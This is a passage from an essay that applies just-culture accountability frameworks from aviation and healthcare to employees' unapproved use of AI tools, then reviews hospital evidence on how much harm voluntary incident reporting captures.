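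Suppose two account managers each paste a client's contract into a free chatbot. One tells the security team, and an audit catches the other. A blame-free employer would punish neither, even if one had meant to leak the terms to a competitor. An employer offering immunity would spare the manager who reported, and an employer offering leniency would reduce that manager's penalty. An employer with a just culture would judge both by what they knew and what risk they took. If they made the same honest mistake, it would discipline neither.

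A just culture gives people less reason to report than immunity does, because a reckless person who reports may still face discipline. It also makes the outcome harder to predict. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whom Reason quoted, complained that US aviation had so many incentive programs that an employee needed to be a lawyer to know whether it was safe to report.

In the 1990s, British Airways told flight crew that it would consider discipline only in rare cases, where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken the risk. Reason noted that crews' safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The reporting system was new in 1990, so reports would probably have increased under other policies too.

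### How Reason and Marx sort unsafe acts

Reason designed a decision tree for judging unsafe acts that contributed to an accident or to a serious near miss. An investigator takes each act separately and works through these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs? Reason was more lenient towards someone who had taken unauthorized medicine for an illness than towards a recreational user.
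3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure?
4. If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? If it was, the act is a possible reckless violation. If it wasn't, Reason called the act a system-induced violation, meaning that the organization largely caused it.
5. If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, could an equally competent and well-motivated peer have made the same mistake? If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.
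6. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history doesn't make this error more blameworthy, but it may mean that the person needs training or a different job.

A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained peer would have done the job better, so the technician failed the peer test. But he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, and Reason attributed the error mainly to the system. Similar reasoning applies to an employee who trusts a chatbot's invented figure because nobody explained that chatbots invent figures.

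Reason considered malicious damage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs wholly unacceptable. He placed knowing violations and possible negligence in a grey area that required careful judgement. He estimated from experience, not from a count, that at least 90% of unsafe acts were blameless. The blameless share is probably lower for forbidden AI use, because far more of it is deliberate.

Marx's scheme is simpler and has become common in hospitals. He distinguished human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour in a 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*. A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made a human error. At-risk behaviour means taking shortcuts that people have convinced themselves are fine, such as a nurse skipping an identity check because she knows the patient. Driving drunk is reckless behaviour.

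ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, guidance from a patient-safety organization, recommends that managers console a person who makes an error and redesign the system that allowed it. They should coach a person who takes a shortcut and remove whatever rewarded it. They should consider discipline for recklessness, which ECRI defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

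Coaching in this sense is a conversation about why the person took the shortcut and what could have gone wrong. ECRI distinguishes it from counselling, which is often the first step in a disciplinary process, and warns that repeating the policy doesn't count as coaching. Most people who take shortcuts already know the rule but no longer see the danger.

### Slips, choices and forbidden tools

Some versions of just culture would protect staff who use forbidden tools no more than the FAA's waiver would. Eurocontrol's magazine issue *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) reproduces a widely used aviation definition under which organizations do not tolerate "wilful violations". In the same issue, Romania's air traffic service lists as one of its founding principles that people should be accountable if they knowingly violate safety procedures or policies.

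Reason's tree covers deliberate breaches and includes a question about the quality of the rule. But it treats a mistake as more blameworthy if the person was knowingly breaking a procedure at the time, because breaking a procedure makes errors more likely and their consequences worse. An analyst who overlooks an invented statistic would therefore be more culpable if it came from a forbidden chatbot than from an approved one. This is a defensible way to assign blame, but it discourages reporting.

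Marx changed his position on knowing violations. According to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), his 2001 scheme had four categories, including knowing violations. His three categories of 2007 did not include them, and he told PSNet that some knowing violations are the right thing to do. ECRI says that what matters is whether someone consciously disregarded a risk, and that knowingly disregarding a policy is often only at-risk behaviour. It criticizes organizations that treat every knowing violation as reckless.

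This version suits AI use best because most people who paste text into a chatbot know there is probably a rule against it, but many have little idea where the text goes or who could read it. Judging them by the risk they understood also means that a first conversation has to explain that risk. Once a manager has explained that the client's terms are now on the servers of a company with no duty to protect them, an employee who does it again can't plausibly claim to have thought it harmless.

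One drawback is that a person can escape discipline by not thinking about risk. Legal definitions of recklessness differ on whether the person must have noticed the risk. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an industry and government group, describes the underlying idea as ignoring a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable person. An employer's policy should state whether recklessness requires that the employee saw the risk or only that the employee should have seen it.

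### When a deliberate breach points to a bad rule

The psychologist Patrick Hudson sorted violations by why people commit them. The table adapts the version in the network's guide, with AI examples added.

| Type of violation | Typical reason | AI example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | "I didn't know we'd broken a rule" | Using an AI feature that appeared in approved software | No blame for the worker; managers examine the procedures |
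| Routine | "Everyone does it this way" | A whole team summarizes meetings with a free chatbot | Check whether the rule is needed; coach everyone who condoned the breach |
| Situational | "We can't follow the rule and do the job" | No approved tool can read the client's files | Workers must report the problem; managers ask who approved the rule |
| For the company's benefit | "I thought this was better for the company" | An agent clears a backlog of customer complaints | Examine the procedure, since this may be an improvement |
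| For personal benefit | "It was easier for me" | A chatbot writes a report that the analyst was meant to research | Warning letter; coach supervisors on setting standards |
| Reckless | "I'll do it my way" | Giving an agent full access to live customer data after being told not to | Dismissal |

Routine violations are the easiest to punish unfairly. A worker interviewed for *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) described a lab whose senior staff taught newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye, although the procedure required weighing them to balance the machine. When the centrifuge exploded, the lab accused the last person to use it, even though nobody had been balancing the tubes and the others had just been luckier. Only two of the 15 laboratory workers in the study said their organizations encouraged reporting.

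Managers often know about unapproved AI use. In a survey covered in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 57% of employees who had shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved AI tools said their direct managers were aware. A manager who has watched a team do this for months has little basis for treating one member's use as a personal failing.

The survey also suggests that many breaches are situational. While 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to treat unapproved use as a possible sign of unmet need, time pressure or curiosity.

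However, a rule that many people break is not necessarily a bad rule. Marx's example was hand-washing, which is necessary even though doctors on their rounds probably did it about half as often as US standards required. Frequent breaches are a reason to find out what makes a rule hard to follow. Many employees paste client data into public chatbots. Employers should still forbid this, but a secure tool that does the same job would make the rule much easier to follow.

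### Four hard cases

A nurse asks an unapproved chatbot for the dose of an antibiotic, checks the answer against the hospital's drug reference and finds that the chatbot invented it. She intended to use the tool but not to cause harm. If she knew the rule and had the drug reference at hand, her act is a possible reckless violation under Reason's fourth question. The investigator must then ask whether she took an unjustified risk. She didn't, because she checked the answer before acting on it. Her manager should thank her, warn other wards about invented doses and ask why the chatbot was quicker than the reference.

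Her conduct would have been worse if she had typed in the patient's name, a separate act with its own risk. It would also have been worse if she had passed on the dose unchecked, even if a pharmacist had caught it and the patient had been just as safe, because checking the dose was what made her use of the chatbot tolerable. In the second case, the manager should coach her, and consider discipline if she knew that chatbots invent doses and didn't care.

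Suppose an analyst pastes client data into a public chatbot a month after a warning. Whether she should be punished depends on what the warning contained. If her manager explained the risk to her, gave her access to a secure tool and saw colleagues switch to it, then she consciously disregarded a risk she understood, and discipline is fair. If the warning was only an email reminding all staff of the AI policy, it shows that she knew the rule, but not that she understood the risk.

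Her earlier breach matters because it led to the warning, which is evidence of what she knew. Under Reason's sixth question, by contrast, a history of honest errors adds no blame. If she reported the second breach herself, the judgement under a just culture would be the same, although an employer might still reduce the penalty to encourage others to report.

An engineer lets a coding agent use a prohibited system because approval takes three weeks. The delay partly explains her choice, and many of her colleagues would probably do the same. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* asks how many people would wait weeks for permission to use a helpful tool. But the peer test works less well for deliberate choices than for mistakes. If most engineers would take the same chance, it is unfair to single her out, but the agent is no less dangerous.

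The manager should weigh her reason for skipping the queue against what the agent could do. If she gave it a disposable copy of the data, the manager should coach her and fix the approval process. If she gave it permission to delete live customer records when she knew there was no backup, a three-week delay doesn't justify the risk, and discipline is appropriate. In either case, whoever runs the approval process should answer for the delay. It also matters whether she told anyone that the process was unworkable. Hudson's scheme requires workers to report such situations, which is fair only if somebody responds.

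The same questions can apply to a manager who knew that his team was using forbidden tools, enjoyed the faster work and did nothing. He intended no harm, but he knew the rule and enforcing it was his job. If head office had refused his requests for an approved tool, his position was much like the engineer's. If he ignored his staff's requests for one, he missed the best chance anyone had to prevent a leak. If he also knew that client data was involved, his conduct was closer to reckless than theirs.

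His tolerance is also a reason not to punish his staff. ECRI warns managers that "What is not corrected is condoned", and Hudson recommends coaching people at every level in response to routine violations. A company that punished only the junior employee whose pasted text became public would repeat the centrifuge lab's mistake. It could instead provide a usable tool, announce a date from which it will enforce the rule, and judge later breaches more strictly. Marx cautioned that employees will call an organization's bluff if it declares something reckless and then doesn't act.

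### Who draws the line

Dekker (2008) argued in *Just culture* that the critical question is who gets to draw the line, rather than where it goes. On this view, blame comes from how people describe an act, rather than from the act itself. The engineer's case supports the argument, since the security team could call what she did an unauthorized breach of access controls, while her own team could call it meeting a deadline. In a Flight Safety Foundation review of a later book, Dekker called the advice to sort acts into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness "really quite useless", because somebody still needs the power to assign the category.

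Recent evidence confirms that the categories are hard to apply. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, health managers, journalists and representatives of patient groups. Each person watched two videos and labelled the behaviours as honest error, at-risk or reckless.

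Only 48.4% of participants' labels matched the researchers' predetermined labels, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for reckless behaviour (67.4%) than for honest error (48.3%) or at-risk behaviour (46.0%). The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and set their own labels by expert consensus, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a participant was wrong. Everyday cases would probably produce more agreement.

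Managers labelled 23.0% of behaviours reckless, compared with 25.3% for primary care staff, 26.1% for hospital staff and 29.8% for the public representatives, so they were not noticeably harsher than staff. Differences between groups in how often they matched the researchers' labels disappeared once the analysis accounted for which videos people had seen. This suggests that, when one person judges alone, replacing a manager with a worker would not make the judgement much more reliable.

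Research at airlines is less reassuring. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* (Schuit and Scott, 2021) used interviews and surveys at airlines in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found that pilots and managers differed in how they saw decisions about culpability, where the line lies and the effect of adding more consequences. Both studies can be right, because the Spanish participants judged fictional strangers, whereas pilots and managers were describing a system in which one group can discipline the other. Staff and managers may agree about an invented case and still distrust each other's motives in a real one.

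Trust also varies between places. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law defines just culture, with an earlier study of Australian pilots. Of the European pilots, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, and 33% said they had failed to report safety information or under-reported it. The Australian figures were 57% and 53%. A legal definition may help, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

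Dekker is right that written categories don't remove the judge's power. Without them, though, an organization would still have to decide what to do about the analyst, and she would have less to cite in her defense. A better answer is to divide the power. Reason suggested that a "jury" of the person's peers decide whether a procedure was workable and whether others would have made the same mistake. For an AI case, a small panel could include someone who does the same job, a security specialist and a manager from another department. Publishing anonymized decisions would help staff predict later ones.

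A panel matters most when managers judge their own rules. The security team that designed a three-week approval process is unlikely to find it unworkable. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), which replaced an earlier just culture guide, is meant to prevent this kind of bias. Before the tool is used, the hospital must have begun a review of the wider system. Someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team must then use the tool together, asking whether the review found the relevant protocol workable and in line with accepted practice. An employer can also check whether a rule is workable with data, such as how long approvals take and how many people gave up waiting.

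Training is another weak point. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at an English hospital trust. The barriers they identified included unfamiliarity with just culture and a lack of formal training for investigators. An employer whose managers have never used these categories should expect inconsistent decisions at first and let staff appeal.

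### Bad luck and carelessness

People judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. Marx described hospitals that looked for someone to blame when a patient was harmed but overlooked the conduct when no one was, especially if a doctor was responsible. In a just culture, the response to recklessness should be the same whether or not it causes harm. ECRI likewise recommends ignoring the severity of the outcome, because a "no harm, no foul" approach also misses the chance to fix the system after a near miss.

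This bias is hard to remove. Lorenzo and colleagues left fatal outcomes out of their videos to keep severity from distorting people's judgements, but a real panel usually knows what happened. Someone could write the panel a summary that stops just before the outcome, although a small company would find it hard to keep the outcome secret.

Outcomes can also affect whose conduct is judged, because some procedures apply only after something goes wrong. Reason intended the decision tree for acts that contributed to an accident or a near miss, and NHS England restricts its tool to concerns raised after a patient safety incident. Employers can avoid judging only the people whose breaches happened to lead to an incident by applying the same steps to breaches found in random audits.

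Another worry is that protection excuses carelessness. The network's guide quotes the American Law Institute's model criminal code, which held that the prospect of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care. It also gives the reply that negligent people don't notice the risk and so can't be deterred. Neither argument is fully convincing, because threats can't deter slips but might make someone pause before pasting a contract into an AI tool.

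Careless people can avoid punishment if their behavior is classed as at-risk. That was the most common label in the Spanish study, at 40.5%, and its boundaries were the least clear. Unlimited coaching would be a blame-free policy for anyone who sounded sincere. Marx accepted that an accountability system can't let people stay if they keep choosing to endanger patients. An employer could treat a repeated breach as reckless once it had explained the risk and provided a workable alternative, as in the analyst's case.

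Reason thought that punishing the few who deserve it also helps everyone else. Colleagues usually know who the habitual rule-benders are, and watching them escape discipline damages morale and the credibility of the system. But he noted that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment. A company that disciplines the analyst nine months later, when a client happens to complain, may cause resentment without deterring further rule-breaking.

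### Repairing the harm

Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) explain in *Restorative Just Culture* that this approach focuses less on rules and proportional consequences than on how an incident affects people, what they now need and who is obliged to provide it. They argue that the usual decision trees are retributive because, in practice, these typically lead to warnings and suspensions.

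When an account manager pastes a client's contract into a chatbot, the client needs to know what happened and whether the chatbot company will delete the text. The account manager could tell the client in person, help arrange the deletion and explain to colleagues how it happened. The department head would be responsible for giving the team a secure tool for summaries. This answers a complaint about immunity, because the client gets an explanation from the person responsible even though nobody is punished.

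One major European airline uses a restorative method for unusual flights. The crew watch a replay built from flight data and discuss what they saw and why they acted as they did. The airline promises not to start any other safety or disciplinary investigation once a crew has requested or accepted a replay. A company could do the same with an AI agent's log, which would show more than the programmer's memory alone.

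The evidence for restorative approaches is promising but thin. A systematic review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, describes a health service that introduced a restorative framework. All 19 incident reviews afterwards produced recommendations, compared with 78.1% before, and the average number of recommendations per incident rose from 1.9 to 3.9, though more recommendations don't necessarily mean fewer incidents. According to *The last resort*, a paper on hospital disciplinary policy, the English health trust Mersey Care saw fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events after adopting a restorative approach, but it may have made other changes at the same time.

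Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues compared seven cases, five from the Dutch armed forces, to identify what makes the approach succeed. They pointed to leadership quality, attention from the media and the courts, and whether the staff involved in the incident took part. Leaders felt pressure to look decisive, which usually meant punishing someone. In one case, a worker told a supervisor six times that a dangerous load was not properly packed or labelled. The load went anyway, and the worker received 15 fines, which the authorities later withdrew. The engineer who complains about a three-week queue and is told to meet the deadline anyway could end up in a similar position.

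Restorative methods work poorly when the person responsible denies what happened or does not intend to stop. For those cases, employers still need to define what conduct is unacceptable and have a fair way to decide who has engaged in it. NHS England combines the two approaches. It tells hospitals to ask first who is hurt, what they need and who is responsible for helping, and to consider an individual's conduct only if the wider review raises a concern about it.

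## How much voluntary reporting finds: evidence from hospitals

Advocates of just culture expect staff to report more once they stop fearing punishment for honest mistakes. Hospitals are a good place to test this because reviewers can read the written record of each patient's care, list the harm they find and check how much of it staff reported.

### What record reviews found

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programs, has done this twice. It began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians read the ones they flagged. The physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or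 not anyone had made a mistake. Some patients needed only brief treatment, and others died.

The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which the systems had captured 40, or 14%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Severity made little difference, since staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Staff had reported every patient fall but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Hospitals train staff to report falls, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and can look like a normal part of a hospital stay.

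Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found an even lower share. They reviewed the records of 795 adult patients at three large US hospitals, all known for their safety programs. The study identified 393 harmful events, of which the hospitals' own reporting systems found four, or 1%. An automated search of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35. The trigger tool found 354, using nurses or pharmacists to search records for clues that something went wrong, such as an antidote or a sudden order to stop a drug, and a physician to confirm any harm.

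The gap between 14% and 1% may arise because HHS OIG counted entries in specialized systems, such as infection-tracking logs, as reports. Its patients were also older. Other research finds similarly low rates. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that found that voluntary reports find about 4% of the events that trigger-based review finds. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers detected harm from antifungal drugs 37 times as often as voluntary reports did.

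HHS OIG repeated its study with patients discharged in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that hospitals missed 49% of events, down from 86% in 2008. But they had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 events they answered for, or 35%. It was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

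The second study also counted events that hospitals found by any kind of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and live patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals therefore seem to have improved largely by searching more actively for events, and the figures don't show that staff became more willing to speak up.

| Study | Patients | Events that reviewers found | Share the hospital's systems had captured |
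|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | Adults at three US hospitals, October 2004 | 393 (by three methods) | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Medicare patients, October 2008 | 293 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Medicare patients, October 2018 | 266 | 35% to 51%, including surveillance |

### Why staff don't report

Most unreported events were ones that staff probably didn't think they should report. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators put 62% of all events in this group. They gave reasons such as the lack of a visible error, or harm that was minor or a known side effect. Another 25% were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it. Reporting all of those would have raised the share of events reported to 38%.

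Fear does not appear among these reasons. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), by Mark Graban, a management consultant with a book on the subject coming out in February, argues from the later study that hospital staff are held back less by fear than by futility, the belief that reporting changes nothing. The data support only part of this argument, because the explanations came from administrators and patient-safety staff. If nurses are afraid of them, they may not know it or may not want to say so.

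There is better evidence that staff are discouraged from reporting when they think it won't change anything. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study and changed a policy after five. Of the 48 captured events on which HHS OIG had enough information in the 2025 study, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. The operators in Dekker and Laursen's study said they reported because they could make a difference.

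Mandatory reporting was also incomplete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the state or to a federal infection-tracking system, but reported five of them. Some hospitals had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the criteria, and others could not tell whether they had reported the event.

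*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) separates the errors that staff didn't notice from those they noticed but didn't report. The researchers checked 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals and found 11,302 prescribing errors, only 36 of which had an incident report. Of the 2,224 errors that could have caused serious harm, staff had detected 580, or 26%, and reported 25.

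Staff detected 26% of serious errors and reported 4.3% of those they detected, so they reported 1.1% of all serious errors. Li and colleagues emphasize the failure to detect errors, which limits what any promise of immunity could achieve. Even if staff had reported every serious error they noticed, the hospitals would still have missed 74%. But staff failed to report an even larger share of the serious errors they did notice, about 96%. Staff who catch a wrong dose usually correct it as part of the job and may never think of it as an incident. An analyst who deletes a chatbot's invented statistic before a report goes out may not think of it as an incident either.

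Staff almost never reported errors in giving drugs. Researchers watched nurses give 5,137 doses and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, 144 of them associated with actual harm. None of the errors had an incident report.

### Estimating what nobody found

Record review misses events too, so its results can't be treated as a complete count. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* warns that one method may miss an event that another finds. Results can also vary widely with the review tool. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* (2025) applied two tools to two groups of 100 patients with similar ages and lengths of stay. One tool found one adverse event and the other found 30.

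Two incomplete sources can be combined to estimate the total number of events. Suppose staff at one hospital report 40 events in a year, a record review finds 50, and 10 events are in both. The hospital knows of 80 different events. The review found 10 of the 40 reported events, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of the events that nobody reported, then its 50 events are a quarter of the total, so about 200 events occurred. Staff would have reported 20% of them, and about 120 would be in neither source.

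If one source records *a* events, the other records *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next.

When there are few matches, a small change in their number changes the estimate a lot. With 7 matches instead of 10, the estimate rises to about 286, and with 13 it falls to about 154. Counting matches also requires deciding correctly whether a vague report and a line in a patient's record describe the same event.

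The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the review is equally likely to find an event whether or not staff reported it. In practice, some events are conspicuous and others are obscure. Suppose the hospital has 20 conspicuous events and 510 obscure ones. Of the conspicuous events, staff report 10, the review finds 16, and eight are in both. Of the obscure events, staff report 30, the review finds 34, and two are in both. The totals would still be 40, 50 and 10, so the hospital would again estimate 200 events. The true number is 530, and staff reported under 8% of them.

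Fear of punishment can produce the same error, because a frightened nurse may leave a mistake out of both the incident report and the patient's record. The estimate will then be too low, and furthest off in the wards where staff hide the most mistakes.

The sources can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. A near miss that a colleague caught in conversation may appear in a report but never in the patient's record, while a slow infection may appear in the record but never be reported. Classen and colleagues' counts of 354, 35 and 4 add up to exactly 393, which leaves no overlap. Either the three methods found entirely different events, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. Without any matches, the formula can't give a total.

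HHS OIG's 14% depends on the same assumption. In the hospital with 200 estimated events, 10 of the 50 events in the review had a report, which gives 20% directly. HHS OIG did the same calculation with its own review, in which 40 of 293 events had a report. The result is a sound estimate of the share of reviewed events that staff reported, but it measures the share of all harm only if reviewers and staff tend to miss different events. If both tend to miss the same obscure events, the true share is below 14%.

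### Why better-led units can show more errors

Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organizations, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators identified drug errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists rated their units in a survey.

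The results went the opposite way. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlations were similar for relationships within the unit and for its perceived performance. The highest detected error rate was about ten times the lowest, at 23.7 against 2.3 per thousand patient-days. The pattern remained after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were.

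Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to reveal them. Three further results support this:

- For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
- Harm from drugs that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership.
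- A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

The nurse manager of the most open unit thought a "nonpunitive environment" was essential, while a nurse in the most authoritarian unit who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial".

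The study covered only eight units, so its correlations are imprecise. Edmondson accepted that the data could not separate how many errors occurred from how many were detected. The well-led units may have made fewer errors, the same number or more. The survey question closest to punishment, on whether people hold mistakes against you, was also more weakly correlated with the error rate (0.44, not significant). Good coaching and working relationships may encourage openness in ways that a promise not to punish doesn't.

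Later research also linked leadership to reported errors, but not always in the same direction. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed more than 1,000 nurses in 78 units. Units reported fewer medication errors when nurses both trusted their manager and had habits such as discussing mistakes and how to avoid them. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012) describes research in which nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes were more likely to report them, and the error rate eventually fell.

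All three findings could be true, since openness might raise the number of reports at first and then reduce it as the unit fixes its problems. Because either a rise or a fall could be a sign of improvement, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety or of a manager's performance. A company that sees reports about AI use triple in one department and stay at zero in another shouldn't conclude that the first department has the problem.

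### Whether just-culture programmes raise reporting

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has surveyed hospital staff about safety for about two decades. Its questions cover whether people think their mistakes are held against them and how often colleagues report errors that did no harm. *Table 6-2. Composite-level Comparative Results* shows that in an early round covering 382 hospitals, only 43% of staff answered favourably on punishment, the lowest score of the 12 topics. Hospitals' scores ranged from 14% to 69%. The average reached 47% in a later round but was still the lowest of any topic. AHRQ has since shortened and revised the questionnaire, so newer scores aren't directly comparable.

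In the same early round, the favourable score for how often staff report errors was 59%. That looks far too high next to HHS OIG's 14%, even though the two measure different things. Staff surveys are useful for learning whether people feel safe, but not how much goes unreported, because respondents can only judge how often colleagues report the errors that respondents know about.

In *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, Edwards (2018) sent a survey to 457 hospitals to test whether those that had adopted just culture did any better. Of the 270 that replied, 211 said they had adopted it. Edwards compared the answers with public quality ratings and AHRQ's surveys. More than half of the adopters believed the policy had helped, but adoption had no association with the quality ratings, and scores for non-punitive response and frequency of reporting had not improved.

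Edwards describes self-reporting in US hospitals as "career suicide", in a passage quoted by HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*. The data can't support that claim, and they are also weak evidence that just culture fails. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted it, so the comparison group is small. Hospitals also meant different things by adoption, and some applied the principles only to nurses. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures"?* (2018) makes the fair point that a hospital can't create a culture just by deciding to have one, so some of the 211 that reported adopting it may have been describing a goal.

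Physician's Weekly (2018) also reports that the 33 hospitals whose respondents thought the effect was strongly positive had a somewhat better process for reviewing colleagues' work. The programme may help where hospitals carry it out properly, or respondents at well-run hospitals may credit it for things that were already good. On this evidence, announcing a just culture probably achieves little by itself.

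More favourable evidence also has problems. An AHRQ webcast, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (AHRQ, 2016), presented initiatives that had raised scores on punishment. An agency looking for success stories will find places where scores rose, including some where they would have risen anyway. The rise in reports at Mersey Care was likewise measured only by a before-and-after comparison within one organization.

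The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) identifies punitive workplaces as a major deterrent to reporting, along with workload and a lack of feedback. It doesn't show how many more reports a hospital would receive if it stopped punishing staff but left their workload unchanged.

A convincing trial would introduce the policy ward by ward in random order, because wards with good managers might otherwise volunteer first. Throughout, reviewers who didn't know which wards had started would read a sample of patient records. The researchers would compare the share of harmful events that staff had reported, not the number of reports.

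Such a trial would have to be large. If staff report 4% of events and reviewers find 300 events before the change and 300 after, about 12 of the first 300 would have been reported. If 18 of the second 300 were reported, the reporting rate would have risen by half, but a difference of six reports could easily be chance. This is one reason not to treat weak evidence for just culture as strong evidence against it.

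### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give a patient a sedative before a scan. She overrode a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet, took out a drug that paralyses the muscles, and missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught admitted the mistake immediately. The hospital fired her and did not report the error to state regulators, although the law required it to.

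Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk, while a criminally negligent person fails to see a risk they should have seen. The jury therefore convicted Vaught without finding that she had met ECRI's condition for considering discipline, which is knowingly taking a risk. A hospital's promise about discipline also doesn't bind prosecutors.

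Nurses' organizations warned that the case would discourage staff from admitting mistakes. This is plausible because Dutch air traffic controllers reportedly filed half as many reports after a trial that ended without any penalty. But measuring an effect on US nurses would require an independent count of errors before and after the case. HHS OIG's two studies can't provide one, because the second examined patients discharged in October 2018, four months before the charges. A fall in reports alone would be hard to interpret, particularly because the pandemic disrupted hospitals between the charges and the verdict.

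The case is better evidence of how reporting a mistake can harm the person who reports it than of how many reports the case prevented. Vaught's openness did not protect her, and staff at other hospitals could easily learn that from the news without knowing their own hospital's policy. An employer that promises immunity for AI mistakes should say which outside bodies, such as regulators, clients or the police, could still act on a report.

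### Unapproved AI use in clinical work

The hospital findings suggest that incident reports would reveal very little about clinicians' unapproved AI use. Unlike most staff in the Australian study, the nurse noticed the error when the chatbot invented an antibiotic dose. But the patient received the right dose, and people often don't consider harmless events reportable. Reporting the error would also mean admitting to using the forbidden tool.

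If the nurse had not caught the error, a pharmacist might have noticed the wrong dose and reported it, probably without knowing that it came from a chatbot. A reviewer reading the patient's record months later would see which dose the nurse gave, but not where she had looked it up. The hospital would have correctly counted a medication error without learning that AI was involved. A hospital could therefore have many AI-related errors and no reports that mention AI.

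Comparing incident reports with patient records would not fix this, because neither is likely to mention the chatbot. The hospital needs a source that can detect use of the tool, such as logs of visits to chatbot sites from ward computers. Staff who use their own phones would still not appear in the logs and might also be the least likely to report, which would make the two-source estimate too low. An anonymous survey can include them, as ICML's did with reviewers whose AI use the hidden phrases had missed.

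A hospital could also learn more from the reports it already receives by adding a question to every medication-error form about what the clinician consulted, with AI tools among the possible answers. Because the form would ask everyone, answering would not single anyone out. The hospital would have to promise not to discipline clinicians for their answers, or they would leave the question blank.

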